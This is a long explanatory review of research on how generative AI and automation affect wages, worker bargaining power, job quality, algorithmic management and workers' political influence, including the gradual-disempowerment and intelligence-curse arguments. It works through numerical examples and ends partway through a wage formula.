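Workers may also accept lower wages because of a threat that isn't real. If an employee believes that f is 40 when it is zero, they may settle for 60 where the employer would have agreed to 80. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 25,000 American workers conducted between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%, and those who used it at work put it at 25%. Yet the paper found no statistically significant change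 in job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations.

Estimates varied widely around the average, and 53% of those who did not use AI at work put the risk below 5%. People who used AI ten hours more a week gave estimates 3.2 percentage points higher on average, even when compared with others in similar occupations. Hartley and colleagues did not ask whether frightened workers demanded less pay, so the link from fear to lower wages is still a conjecture.

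Fear of losing jobs to new technology could even help some workers. Byambasuren cites research on American teamsters in the early 1900s, when motor trucks were about to replace horses. Young people avoided the occupation, and employers had to pay more to those who entered it to make up for its poor prospects. Byambasuren also cites a study which found that Americans who feared losing their jobs to automation were more inclined to join a union.

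### AI and workers' own outside options

AI can also improve workers' alternatives. A designer who can leave bookkeeping, marketing and coding to software may find it easier to become self-employed, and job seekers can use AI to find openings and write applications. If these improvements raised b from 40 to 60 in the third row of the table, the wage would return to 70, its level before AI.

b may not rise that much. The freelancer's clients also have AI, so they too can refuse to pay much more than the software costs. Self-employment also becomes easier for everyone at once, so more freelancers compete for the same clients. If all applicants use AI to send more applications, employers have more to read for the same number of jobs.

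Workers in the United States have become less likely to leave jobs exposed to AI. If their options had improved on balance, they should be leaving more readily. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) uses employment histories from online profiles to compare more and less exposed occupations within the same firms, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The data cover knowledge-intensive industries such as finance, information and professional services.

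An increase in exposure from the 10th to the 90th percentile was associated with a fall of 2.8 percentage points in the share of workers who moved directly to another job in a year, more than a quarter of its earlier level. Departures into lasting non-employment did not change significantly. Pay in exposed jobs fell behind, with no detectable change in employment. The comparison is within firms, so a general slump in hiring at some companies can't explain the result, which also holds after accounting for remote work. The researchers conclude that exposed workers have worse outside opportunities. Some of these workers may have had offers but been too nervous to take them, which can't be determined from the data.

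### Competition among employers

If several employers want the same person, their offers push b up towards the most any of them would pay. In the example, that maximum is 80, more than the worker earned before AI, so the whole loss comes from a lack of competition. Leduc and Liu likewise find that a more competitive labour market reduces the effect of the threat on wages. But if every employer can use the same software, competition can't push pay above the ceiling.

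*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which small firms that employ people survive alongside firms run by AI and, by competing for workers, keep human wages above the outside option. As AI gets better at coordinating work, AI firms can grow very large and undercut these small firms. When the last small firm closes, wages drop to the outside option. Losing a small employer can therefore affect pay more than its share of total output suggests.

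Azar and colleagues also tested whether employers' power over workers has grown, by measuring how strongly departures respond to pay. On average, 1% lower pay was associated with about 2.3% more departures. After the release of ChatGPT, this response changed little in occupations with low exposure but weakened significantly in highly exposed ones, so employers there now lose fewer workers when they pay less. Of the available studies, this one comes closest to testing the argument on generative AI. But the same pattern would appear if rival firms needed fewer people for such work. The study provides evidence that b has fallen, but it doesn't show whether a rise in f is also holding down pay.

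## The case that AI removes well-paid jobs without removing employment

A threat to automate lowers pay only if the employer can cut wages, and many wages can't be cut far. A union contract may cover the whole industry, a licensing rule may keep out cheaper competitors, or the employer may pay well so that staff are afraid to lose their jobs. An employer that can't cut the wage can still eliminate the job. The worker then takes a job that pays less, so employment stays the same while the average job gets worse.

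A firm can stop paying workers a premium without replacing them. It can redesign the job so that it no longer needs the extra care the premium paid for, or monitor staff so closely that it no longer has to pay them extra to behave well. The workers often keep the same job title.

### Automating the jobs that pay a premium

Suppose a worker earns 27 for work that a machine could do for 24. The worker's next-best job pays 20 and is just as demanding, so 7 of the 27 is a worker rent. The firm buys the machine and gains 3, while the worker moves to the other job and loses 7. Their combined loss of 4 is also the economy's loss. The work gets done either way, but the machine uses resources worth 24, whereas keeping the worker in the job would forgo only the 20 they could produce elsewhere.

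A machine costing 18 would also displace the worker, but the firm would save 9 and society would gain 2. The waste comes from machines that cost between 20 and 27, which firms would not buy if the job paid 20, the wage without the rent.

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) adds rents, or wages above what workers could earn elsewhere, to the task model, in which firms assign each task to people or machines. It shows that firms tend to automate well-paid tasks first, because replacing those workers saves more even when a new technology can do well-paid and badly paid tasks equally well. Firms already employ too few people in these jobs, since they stop hiring once an extra worker's output no longer covers the high wage. Displaced workers therefore move to jobs where an extra person adds less to output.

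The argument depends on pay being rigid. If the worker in the example could offer to stay for 23, the firm would save 4 by accepting instead of 3 by buying the machine, and the worker would lose 4 instead of 7, so the firm wouldn't buy the machine. This would be the wage bargain again, with automation as the employer's alternative to a deal. Acemoglu and Restrepo rule out such offers by holding each job's premium fixed, though they note that their results require only that premiums don't adjust fully. They also assume that everyone who loses a job finds another, so their model can explain how good jobs might disappear under full employment, but it is no evidence that employment would stay high.

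### American pay from 1980 to 2016

To test the theory, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the United States. They then estimated what share of each group's tasks machines took over between 1980 and 2016. No statistical agency records this, so they inferred it from the fall in labour's share of income in each of 49 industries. They kept the part of the fall they could predict from the industry's use of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery, and assigned it to the groups that did the industry's routine work. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15–20% of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

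After controlling for education, sex and industry trends, losing an extra 10 percentage points of tasks was associated with a group's average pay being about 20% lower relative to other groups. Lower demand for these workers could explain this even if they had earned no rents, so the researchers looked at how the losses were spread within each group. A general fall in demand should reduce everyone's pay by about the same percentage, whereas a loss of good jobs should mainly reduce the pay of the better paid.

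It did. For the same extra 10 points, pay fell by about 16% between the 5th and 40th percentiles of a group, by 25–30% between the 70th and 90th, and at the 99th by about as much as at the bottom. On a graph that runs from the lowest paid to the highest, the changes form a U. Acemoglu and Restrepo's reading is that the lowest paid had no rents to lose, while some of the best-paid tasks were still beyond machines. The spread of pay inside the exposed groups narrowed, even as the gaps between groups widened. (The comparison is between positions in the pay scale in 1980 and 2016, not between the same people at two dates.)

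Unpleasant jobs also pay more, and automating them would produce a similar U without a loss of rents. The researchers used a 1977 survey of working conditions to remove this part of pay, and their estimate of the rent in the lost jobs fell from 37% to 28%. They also used a method that doesn't rely on the U, checking whether exposed groups had moved out of jobs that probably paid rents. They identified these jobs in several ways: high pay for similar workers, large pay cuts for people who were laid off, and low quit rates. The estimates ranged from 19% to 44.5%, with a central figure of 35%, the same premium as in the example above.

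The low quit rates are the best answer to the objection that high pay only makes up for unpleasant work, because if it did, workers would have no special reason to stay. But low quit rates can also mean that workers have nowhere better to go.

Acemoglu and Restrepo then estimated the effects on the whole economy. They attribute 52% of the rise in pay inequality between groups since 1980 to automation, with 42 percentage points coming from lower demand for displaced workers and 10 from lost rents. Lost rents matter more for the level of pay than for inequality. In their model, automation reduced the real wages of men without a college degree by 8% over the period, but would have reduced them by only 2.4% without the loss of rents. It raised the average American's real wage by 0.5%, and would have raised it by 4.5% without that loss.

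The most striking estimate, that the loss of good jobs cancelled 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation, is also the least certain. The 60% figure corresponds to rents of 20%, and the 90% figure to rents of 35%. With rents of 50%, automation would have made the economy less productive. The calculation also assumes that machines cut the cost of every automated task by 30%, a figure that comes from industrial robots. In the simplest version of the formula, doubling that saving would halve the share of the gains lost.

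It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI, because the data end in 2016 and concern routine work in factories and offices. Acemoglu and Restrepo find tentative signs that the loss of rents was already slowing, as one would expect if firms automate the tasks with the highest rents first. Generative AI could restart that loss in professions whose work older machines couldn't do. But some of these professions earn rents because of licensing, and rules that reserve work for licensed people may also keep software from doing it.

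How much displaced workers lose also depends on what work they find next. Plotkin (2026), in *Digital Adoption, Labor Demand, and Worker Earnings*, linked official employment records to data from a large food-delivery platform. Restaurants that joined the platform replaced their own staff's hours one for one with platform workers' hours, so the work moved outside the firm. Their existing staff lost little, because those who had to leave found other formal jobs. Workers at competing restaurants that stayed off the platform lost more, and those restaurants were more likely to close. Restaurant jobs seldom pay much more than their workers could earn elsewhere, so the small losses there tell us little about better-paid occupations.

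### When adequate work becomes easy

AI can also make a job worse without taking over any of its tasks. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) starts from the fact that employers often can't observe how much care a worker takes. They can see the result and pay for success, but they can't fine the worker for failure.

Suppose that careful work always produces something worth 100. Minimal work produces it 70% of the time and otherwise produces nothing. The worker's outside option is 10. Before AI, careful work costs the worker 20 in effort and minimal work costs 10.

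If the firm pays w for success, a careful worker ends up with w − 20 and one who coasts can expect 0.7w − 10. Being careful is worthwhile only if 0.3w is at least 10, so the firm has to pay 33.3. A wage of 30 would be enough to attract the worker, so the extra 3.3 is a rent. The firm makes 66.7. If it accepted minimal effort and paid a flat 20, it would make only 50, so it offers the good job.

AI now reduces the effort of careful work to 18 and the effort of minimal work to 2. At the old wage, a worker would net 15.3 from careful work and 21.3 from minimal work, so the worker does the minimum. To make careful work worthwhile again, the firm would have to pay 53.3.

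| | Careful work before AI | Careful work with AI | Minimal effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Expected pay | 33.3 | 53.3 | 12 |
| Cost of effort to the worker | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Worker's net gain | 13.3 | 35.3 | 10 |
| Firm's profit | 66.7 | 46.7 | 58 |
| Net gain and profit together | 80 | 82 | 68 |

The firm compares the last two columns and chooses minimal effort at a flat wage of 12. Careful work with AI would create the most value, but the firm would have to give the worker too much of it. Pay drops by almost two-thirds. Most of that drop reflects easier work, so the worker's net gain falls by less, from 13.3 to 10. Profit also falls, from 66.7 to 58, so both sides are worse off even though AI has made both kinds of work easier.

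Fahn and colleagues argue that firms often can't keep AI out even if it reduces their profits, because at the existing wage every worker is better off using it, and a chatbot is easy to use unnoticed. They cite a survey in which only about 40% of firms paid for an official subscription, although employees widely used personal AI tools for work.

A better outside option can lead the firm to keep offering the good job. If it were 25 instead of 10, the firm would have paid 45 before AI. With AI, it would still want careful work and would pay 53.3, so the worker would gain. In this example, the firm switches to the bad job only if the outside option is below 21.3. But when Fahn and colleagues extend the model to a whole labour market, lower profits lead firms to post fewer vacancies. Jobs become harder to find, which worsens the outside option and leads more firms to switch to bad jobs. In some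 cases, total employment also falls.

All of this is theory, and its key assumption is that AI reduces the effort needed for adequate work more than the effort needed for excellent work. Fahn and colleagues base this assumption on studies of writing and customer support in which AI helped the weaker performers most. That evidence is indirect because the studies compare people of different ability, while the model compares the same person working hard and coasting.

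AI that checked a worker's output for errors might have the opposite effect. Suppose it reduced the effort of careful work from 20 to 10 and of minimal work from 10 to 5. The firm would keep the good job, pay 20 for it and make 80. But the worker's net gain would fall to 10, because coasting would save less effort and the firm would no longer need to pay extra to prevent it. In this example the worker loses the rent under either assumption, and the choice of assumption affects only whether the firm gains.

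### An old argument about deskilling

Fahn and colleagues connect their model to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which argued that employers simplify and standardise jobs to depend less on workers' skill and judgement. The classic case is a craft job broken into simple steps. In the bad job model, workers can keep the same tasks but lose discretion and responsibility for quality. A claims handler, for example, might still process claims but approve whatever the software suggests instead of investigating unusual ones. Fahn and colleagues expect such jobs to have smaller bonuses and smaller pay differences between people who do the same work.

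Simpler work can benefit people who were not skilled enough to do it before. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans discusses an essay which argues that technologies that simplify work often raise the pay of less expert workers, because they can now do more. Gans compares such technologies to teaching, since both spread a skill and make it less scarce, which hurts anyone who was earning a premium for it. If software lets nurses do work that only doctors could do before, the nurses' pay may rise while the doctors' premium shrinks. In the bad job model nobody gains in this way, because the same worker stays in a job that now requires less skill.

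### Watching workers instead of paying them

Better surveillance can also remove the need to motivate workers with a high wage. Suppose shirking saves a worker e in effort, and the employer catches a shirker with probability d and fires them. The worker then loses whatever the job paid above their outside option. The worker has no incentive to shirk if this premium, multiplied by d, is at least e, so the smallest premium that deters shirking is e/d, which falls as better surveillance raises d.

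If e is 10 and the employer catches half of all shirkers, the premium is 20. Ten of that compensates the worker for the effort, and the other 10 is a rent. If software lets the employer catch 90% of shirkers, the premium falls to about 11 and the rent to about 1. For a worker with an outside option of 40, the wage drops from 60 to about 51. The worker has the same skills, produces the same output and is no easier to replace than before.

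The reasoning comes from efficiency-wage theory, which holds that firms may pay more than they need to fill a post because the higher wage makes people work harder. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published the standard shirking model in 1984. In *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change*, Skott and Guy (2007) used the theory to question the common view that computers had widened pay gaps by making skill more valuable. They gave the example of truck drivers, whose employers had only a rough idea of where they were before the 1980s. Satellites later tracked the truck and sometimes the behaviour of its engine. Driving took as much skill as before, but drivers had less chance to benefit from slack in the schedule.

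Skott and Guy model two groups of workers who are identical until employers get better at monitoring one group. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one group's work with the other's. The table shows the monitored group before and after a large improvement in monitoring, with wages as multiples of unemployment benefit.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort | Wage | Unemployment | Wage of the other group |
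|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 → 0.72 | 4.45 → 5.73 | 21% → 18% | 4.45 → 5.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 → 0.69 | 4.45 → 4.63 | 21% → 19% | 4.45 → 6.73 |
| 0.09 | 0.45 → 0.61 | 4.45 → 2.55 | 21% → 25% | 4.45 → 8.11 |

Monitored workers do more in every case. When firms can easily substitute the extra work for other work, they hire more of these workers and pay them better, so losing power leaves the workers better off even after allowing for the harder work. When the two kinds of work have to go together, the extra effort creates a glut of monitored labour, and its wage collapses. In the middle case, most of the wage gain comes early. Over the second half of the improvement in monitoring, monitored workers raise their effort by about 10%, but their real wage falls slightly and their pay relative to the other group falls by about 12%. Skott and Guy think this resembles what happened to low-paid workers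 in the United States and Britain, although they don't claim that monitoring explains all of it.

AI can also make it harder to monitor workers who used to watch one another. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models a firm that replaces some members of a team with AI and finds that the firm may have to pay the remaining members more because their incentives have changed.

### Algorithmic management in practice

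Algorithmic management is the modern counterpart of the satellite tracker. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* defines it as using software to automate some or all of human managers' tasks. It is common in the United States. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of workers said their devices were monitored, 27% said their location was monitored, and 40% got their schedules or assignments at least partly from automated tools. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) found that such control is the norm for Europeans who work remotely through online platforms. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) reports that three-quarters of those surveyed said their time was constantly tracked, and half said their screens were monitored.

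The evidence on working conditions is broader than the evidence on pay. Using a survey of workers in all 27 EU countries, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), published through the European Commission, found that people under algorithmic management had less autonomy, found it harder to take breaks and were under more stress. The link was strongest where software set how people did their tasks or how fast they worked, and it was worse for those subject to several such practices at once. It also varied considerably between countries, which suggests that laws and management habits matter. These are correlations, and firms may be quicker to install the software where work was already hectic.

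There is some direct evidence on pay for truck drivers, an example Skott and Guy use. Monaco and Belman (2004), in *An Econometric Analysis of the Impact of Technology on the Work Lives*, found that drivers with satellite systems may have earned less per mile. But they drove about 22,000 more miles a year and earned 17.6% more annually. Better routing and less waiting explain part of the extra mileage. Whether these drivers were better off depends on how much of the rest came from extra work, which annual earnings don't measure.

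*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers who had used data protection law to obtain their records. Uber used to keep a fixed part of each fare, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, under which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. Over the following year, Uber took a larger median cut, and as much as 50% of the fare on some trips. Passengers paid more, but most of the drivers earned less per hour after inflation and spent more unpaid time waiting for jobs.

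Uber gained here from knowing more than its drivers, and shirking had little to do with it. The app didn't show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber barred them from asking. A driver who can't see the company's cut has trouble judging whether a trip is worth taking or whether another platform would pay better. An Uber spokesman had earlier said that the highest reported cuts disappear when averaged over a week, and that the company's share had been stable for years. The study's drivers were volunteers recruited through an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so they may not be typical. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effects of the new pricing from those of other changes, such as a rise in the number of drivers.

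The use of AI to set individual workers' pay may be spreading beyond gig work, though the evidence so far is more about what vendors sell than what employers do. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* describes a review of 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers. The reviewers judged 20 of them highly likely to offer products that use machine learning and surveillance data to set individual pay.

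Monitoring doesn't reliably make people work harder. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, randomly assigned digital surveillance to workers in an online labour market and found no significant average effect on their performance. Output fell when the employer didn't use workers' past performance to justify its decision to monitor them or stop monitoring them. Earlier research reviewed in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) is mixed. A field experiment in call centres was consistent with some employees shirking when they can get away with it, but another study found that monitoring beyond a certain level reduced effort. If watched workers feel distrusted and do less, a firm that monitors closely may still have to pay a wage premium.

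Workers may object less to lower pay when their manager is an AI. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 participants did production tasks in the computer game Minecraft under a human manager, an AI manager or both. The AI gave lower ratings and cut pay by 40%, yet participants stayed as motivated as before and felt no less fairly treated. But the task was short and they didn't depend on it for a living. Employees who lose 40% of their wages have stronger reasons to complain or leave.

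## The case that workers who are less needed lose political influence

Workers who lose ground to employers can seek help through politics. A government can raise the minimum wage, protect unions, or tax the owners of machines and spend the money on everyone else. Some researchers doubt that this would still work in an economy that runs largely on AI. They think a government looks after its citizens partly because it needs them, so a government that needed people's work less would have less reason to listen to them.

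### A pressure that nobody designed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy and the state even if no AI rebels and nobody wants it to happen. People have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit control, because large institutions can't function without them. A company has to offer terms its staff will accept and make things that wage earners will buy. A state needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and fight its wars. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

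Nobody designed governments' dependence on people's work as a safeguard, so no law protects it. If AI replaced workers, officials and soldiers, the pressure on governments to serve people would fade, even if people kept all their legal rights.

Competition would push companies and governments to replace workers even if they weren't hostile to them. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would come to seem irresponsible once machines were better at it. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said, arguing that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

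The economist Tyler Cowen doubts this argument, asking in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" He points out that any one person has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against them, but societies rarely do so except against extreme criminals. He also sees no reason to expect AIs in China and America to collude against humanity, and he expects AI to be cheap and widely owned, with lasting checks and balances. His point about collusion doesn't address Kulveit and colleagues' main mechanism, since companies that replace their staff to keep up with rivals don't need to collude. His point about ownership is a stronger objection, because people who owned the machines would still have money to spend and taxes to pay.

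### Growing richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy but stay materially well off, and may become much richer. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs. The same distinction applies to the state. Citizens may live comfortably under a government they can't influence, or they may lose its protection as well.

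Pay can rise while labour's share of income falls. If output grew tenfold while real wages only doubled, companies that used to earn most of their money from wage earners would earn most of it from other customers, and would have more reason to build, invest and lobby with those customers in mind. Workers could therefore lose relative influence while employment stayed high, living standards rose and the usual statistics looked good. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that a lower labour share could raise wages in twelve industrialised economies, but warns that democratic governments could become less stable if workers own little of the capital.

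However, Kulveit and colleagues mostly assume that AI replaces human labour. They expect labour's share to fall towards zero, and in their illustration wages rise for a while and then collapse. Duvenaud concedes that people might always be employable at some wage, but he thinks companies may not find them worth the trouble, just as employers today don't want 12-year-olds who would work for a dollar an hour.

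### If people keep working for a shrinking share

If people keep their jobs, their leverage depends on what would happen if they stopped working. Labour's share of income is an unreliable guide to that, but in Restrepo's model, where computers can do all essential work, a general strike would reduce output by half when labour's share is 50% and by only 1% when it is 1%. Everyone has a job in both cases, but workers have almost no leverage in the second.

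The threat of automation has a milder effect. In the earlier bargaining example, losing the worker would cost the employer 30 before AI and 20 once software can do the job.

If labour's share falls because unions weaken or employers watch their staff more closely, a strike would still do as much damage. An employer can easily replace any one of these workers, but not all of them. They still have the kind of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with, although they may struggle to organise and use it.

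A state can also stop depending on soldiers and officials while everyone else stays in work. If drones and software did most of a country's fighting and administration, its government would need less cooperation from the public, even if the country had full employment, with people working in hospitals, shops and building sites.

Another part of the argument does require mass unemployment. Duvenaud expects people who live on government payments to become full-time activists, since lobbying for bigger payments would be their only way to get ahead. He thinks this would make politics so unstable that governments would shut citizens out of politics. People who earn even low wages have some income that doesn't come from the government, and less time for protest.

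People whose work is less needed can still have political influence in a state that depends on other people's work. The right to vote doesn't depend on having a job, and political parties court pensioners, who produce little for the market. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research in which workers displaced by technology moved towards populism even where the state compensated them, so people who are worse off economically can still affect elections. These examples are weak evidence about how much influence people would have in a state that needs hardly anyone's work.

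### Oil states and the "intelligence curse"

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a related argument about what governments and companies choose to invest in. They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten those in power, through votes or revolt. A state that depends on its citizens' output has a reason to pay for schools, roads and courts, which make citizens more productive, but it would lose that reason if it depended on the output of AI instead. They call this the intelligence curse. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that humans in general will lose control, Drago and Laine expect the people who run states and AI companies to gain power, at least for a while.

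The state's financial incentive to educate workers can weaken even if nobody loses a job. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state 10 and adds 15 to the taxes a worker later pays, for a gain of 5. If AI holds down the pay of educated workers so that the extra taxes come to only 8, the state loses 2 on a worker who is still employed. Taxes on AI companies might let the state pay for far more schooling, but it would no longer have a financial reason to do so.

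The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that countries with a lot of oil or minerals tend to be worse governed and often poorer than others. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the political version to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He defined a rentier state by the large payments it receives directly from abroad, typically for oil. Its government doesn't have to tax its citizens, so it is more independent of them and can afford to bribe pressure groups and suppress dissidents. Later writers described such states by reversing the slogan of the American Revolution to "no representation without taxation".

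Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its offices and army. AI would keep improving and could replace those people too.

Oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted by Drago and Laine, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had the same autocrat for decades. Oman expanded public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010.

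Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. If so, a government may look after people whose work it doesn't need, as long as it fears them. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people for long, because AI surveillance could detect a revolt early and cheap drones could defeat it.

Norway is the best-known exception. According to Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011), it has combined high growth with low inequality, while natural resources have on average held back the economies of countries rich in them. Norway pays its oil income into a fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Before it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable civil service, little corruption and critical media. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering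 oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for countries that have strong institutions before AI transforms their economies, although Drago and Laine think few states are as well run as Norway.

Researchers also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. A 2009 paper by the economists Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad, discussed in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?*, suggests that resource wealth may be associated with higher growth on average and have no consistent effect on the quality of institutions.

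Smith and Waldner accept that most published studies find a political curse, but they think few of these studies can separate cause from effect. A badly governed country may fail to develop any industry except oil, and will then look dependent on oil even if oil did no harm. The pattern also varies by region. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have remained autocratic. Indonesia and Mexico became democracies despite their oil, and one scholar argued that oil helped keep Venezuela democratic for decades.

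Smith and Waldner conclude that any political curse from oil is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, the evidence disappears when they correct for survivorship bias, the error of studying only the states that lasted. They think oil may have helped some new democracies survive. Oil revenue evidently doesn't determine how a government treats its citizens, and existing institutions and political alliances matter a great deal.

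The comparison with oil tests only part of Drago and Laine's argument, because oil gives a government money without making its citizens' work less useful. Norwegians still teach, build and serve in the army. Norway's success is therefore most relevant to an economy where AI companies pay much of the tax but most people still do valuable work. It is less relevant to one where AI has also replaced soldiers and officials.

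### What won people votes, welfare and schools

Some older history supports the idea that people gain power when rulers need them. Drago and Laine cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and they dominated the battlefield. Once iron made it possible to arm a large part of the population, mass infantry replaced the charioteers, power became less centralised and economic inequality fell. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives the example of Japan's samurai, who lost their place in society when conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat the best swordsmen. Both cases link military usefulness to wealth or status, but neither shows that soldiers gained a say in government.

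The evidence on voting is harder to interpret. Democracy began to spread at about the same time as industry, and industrialised countries are more likely to be democratic. Employers and governments needed workers more as industry grew, which may have helped workers demand the vote. Tech Policy Press' *When We Are No Longer Needed* offers another explanation, that economic development narrowed the gap between rich and poor. The rich then had less to fear from giving poorer people the vote, because a smaller gap meant less demand for redistribution.

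Both explanations imply that democracy would be at risk if AI made workers less valuable and concentrated wealth. Garfinkel (2021) argues in *Is democracy a fad?* that automation could lead to demands for radical redistribution and give elites more reason to resist democracy. The explanations differ if ownership of AI is widespread. Under the second explanation, democracy could last even if hardly anyone's work was needed, because the rich would have little to fear from voters.

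Fear of revolution may explain the welfare state better than the need for workers does. Carvalho argues that the upheavals of industrialisation raised the threat of socialist revolution, and that all advanced economies responded with unemployment insurance, pensions, and public education and health care. He thinks AI could end the mutual dependence of workers and owners and give elites a reason to undo these reforms, but he presents this as an unlikely, extreme outcome.

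Schooling is the most studied case, and it doesn't fit the argument neatly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan to support the idea that states educate their citizens because they depend on those citizens. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2020), Paglayan used 200 years of data and found that, on average, becoming a democracy had little or no effect on primary school enrolment. State-controlled primary schools appeared about a century before democracy, and in three-quarters of the countries that became democratic, most people already had access to them.

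Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination*, argues that undemocratic governments built schools in response to internal conflict, to strengthen the state. Absolutist Prussia was among the first to do so. American politicians also became more interested in schools after uprisings in the late eighteenth century. In UC San Diego Today's *Education Systems Were First Designed to Suppress Dissent*, Paglayan describes a letter that Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison soon after Shays' Rebellion. Jefferson wanted schools to teach citizens to express discontent by voting, not by violence.

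If Paglayan is right, the spread of schooling is poor evidence that governments valued people's work or that workers had political influence. But these governments still depended on their people keeping the peace, and schools were one way to secure that. Cheap and effective AI policing could weaken this motive for schooling, even in a country where everyone had a job.

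## The case that workers gain even as their share of income falls

Some economists expect AI to shrink labour's share of income and still raise wages. The average wage is labour's share multiplied by output per worker, so it rises if output per worker grows enough to more than offset the smaller share. If each worker produces 100 and labour's share is 60%, the average wage is 60. If AI then raises output per worker to 150 while labour's share falls to 50%, the average wage rises to 75. At a 50% share, the average wage would fall only if output per worker grew by less than 20%.

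### Two thresholds for substitution

The outcome depends partly on the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, finds one threshold above which AI reduces labour's share and a higher one above which it reduces wages. In this model, people and AI do the work together, using physical capital such as buildings and ordinary machines. Output is

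Y = K^α × [H^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

where K is physical capital, H is hours of human work, a is the amount of AI and φ is AI's productivity. Physical capital's share of income, α, is 0.33. The number ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

If hours and physical capital stay the same, 1% more AI changes the wage by this percentage:

(1 − α)s − ρs

Here s is the fraction of AI and labour's combined income that goes to AI. The first term is the growth in output, and the second is the fall in labour's share. Labour's share falls if ρ is positive, meaning σ is above 1. The wage falls only if ρ is larger than 1 − α, meaning σ is above 1/α, or about 3. When σ is between 1 and about 3, wages rise while labour's share falls.

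Wabenga Yango sets σ at 2 and s at about 0.21. At these values, a 10% increase in AI raises output by about 1.4% and wages by about 0.35%, while labour's share of income falls by about 1%, from 53.2% to 52.7%. The table applies the same formula to other elasticities, keeping s constant.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.4% | +2.1% | +3.4% |
| 1 | +1.4% | 0 | +1.4% |
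| 2 | +1.4% | −1.0% | +0.35% |
| 3.03 | +1.4% | −1.4% | 0 |
| 5 | +1.4% | −1.6% | −0.3% |

Wabenga Yango considers an elasticity above 3 implausible, because published estimates lie between about 0.4 and 1.3. But those estimates measure how easily firms have replaced labour with capital in general, and direct estimates for AI are scarce. AI that could do nearly every task would presumably have a much higher elasticity than older machines. Restrepo models the extreme case, an economy in which a worker is interchangeable with a quantity of compute.

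The higher threshold also depends on physical capital staying fixed. Wages fall at high elasticities because workers share the same buildings and machines with a growing amount of AI. The formula for output implies that wages would not fall at any elasticity if physical capital grew in step with the combined work of people and AI. In Wabenga Yango's simulations, however, investors at first move money out of physical capital and into AI.

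### The share at which wages are highest

*Resolving the automation paradox*, by the economists David Autor and B. N. Kausik, examines which labour share would maximise wages. As firms hand more work to machines, labour's share of income falls, but output per hour rises if the economy has plenty of capital to do that work. The extra output more than makes up for the smaller share up to a point, after which further automation lowers wages.

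Autor and Kausik prove that, with competitive markets and constant returns to scale, this point depends only on k, capital per hour of work. In the simplest case, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, and output per hour is k^(1−λ), where λ is labour's share of income. The wage is λ times output per hour. Suppose k is 10.

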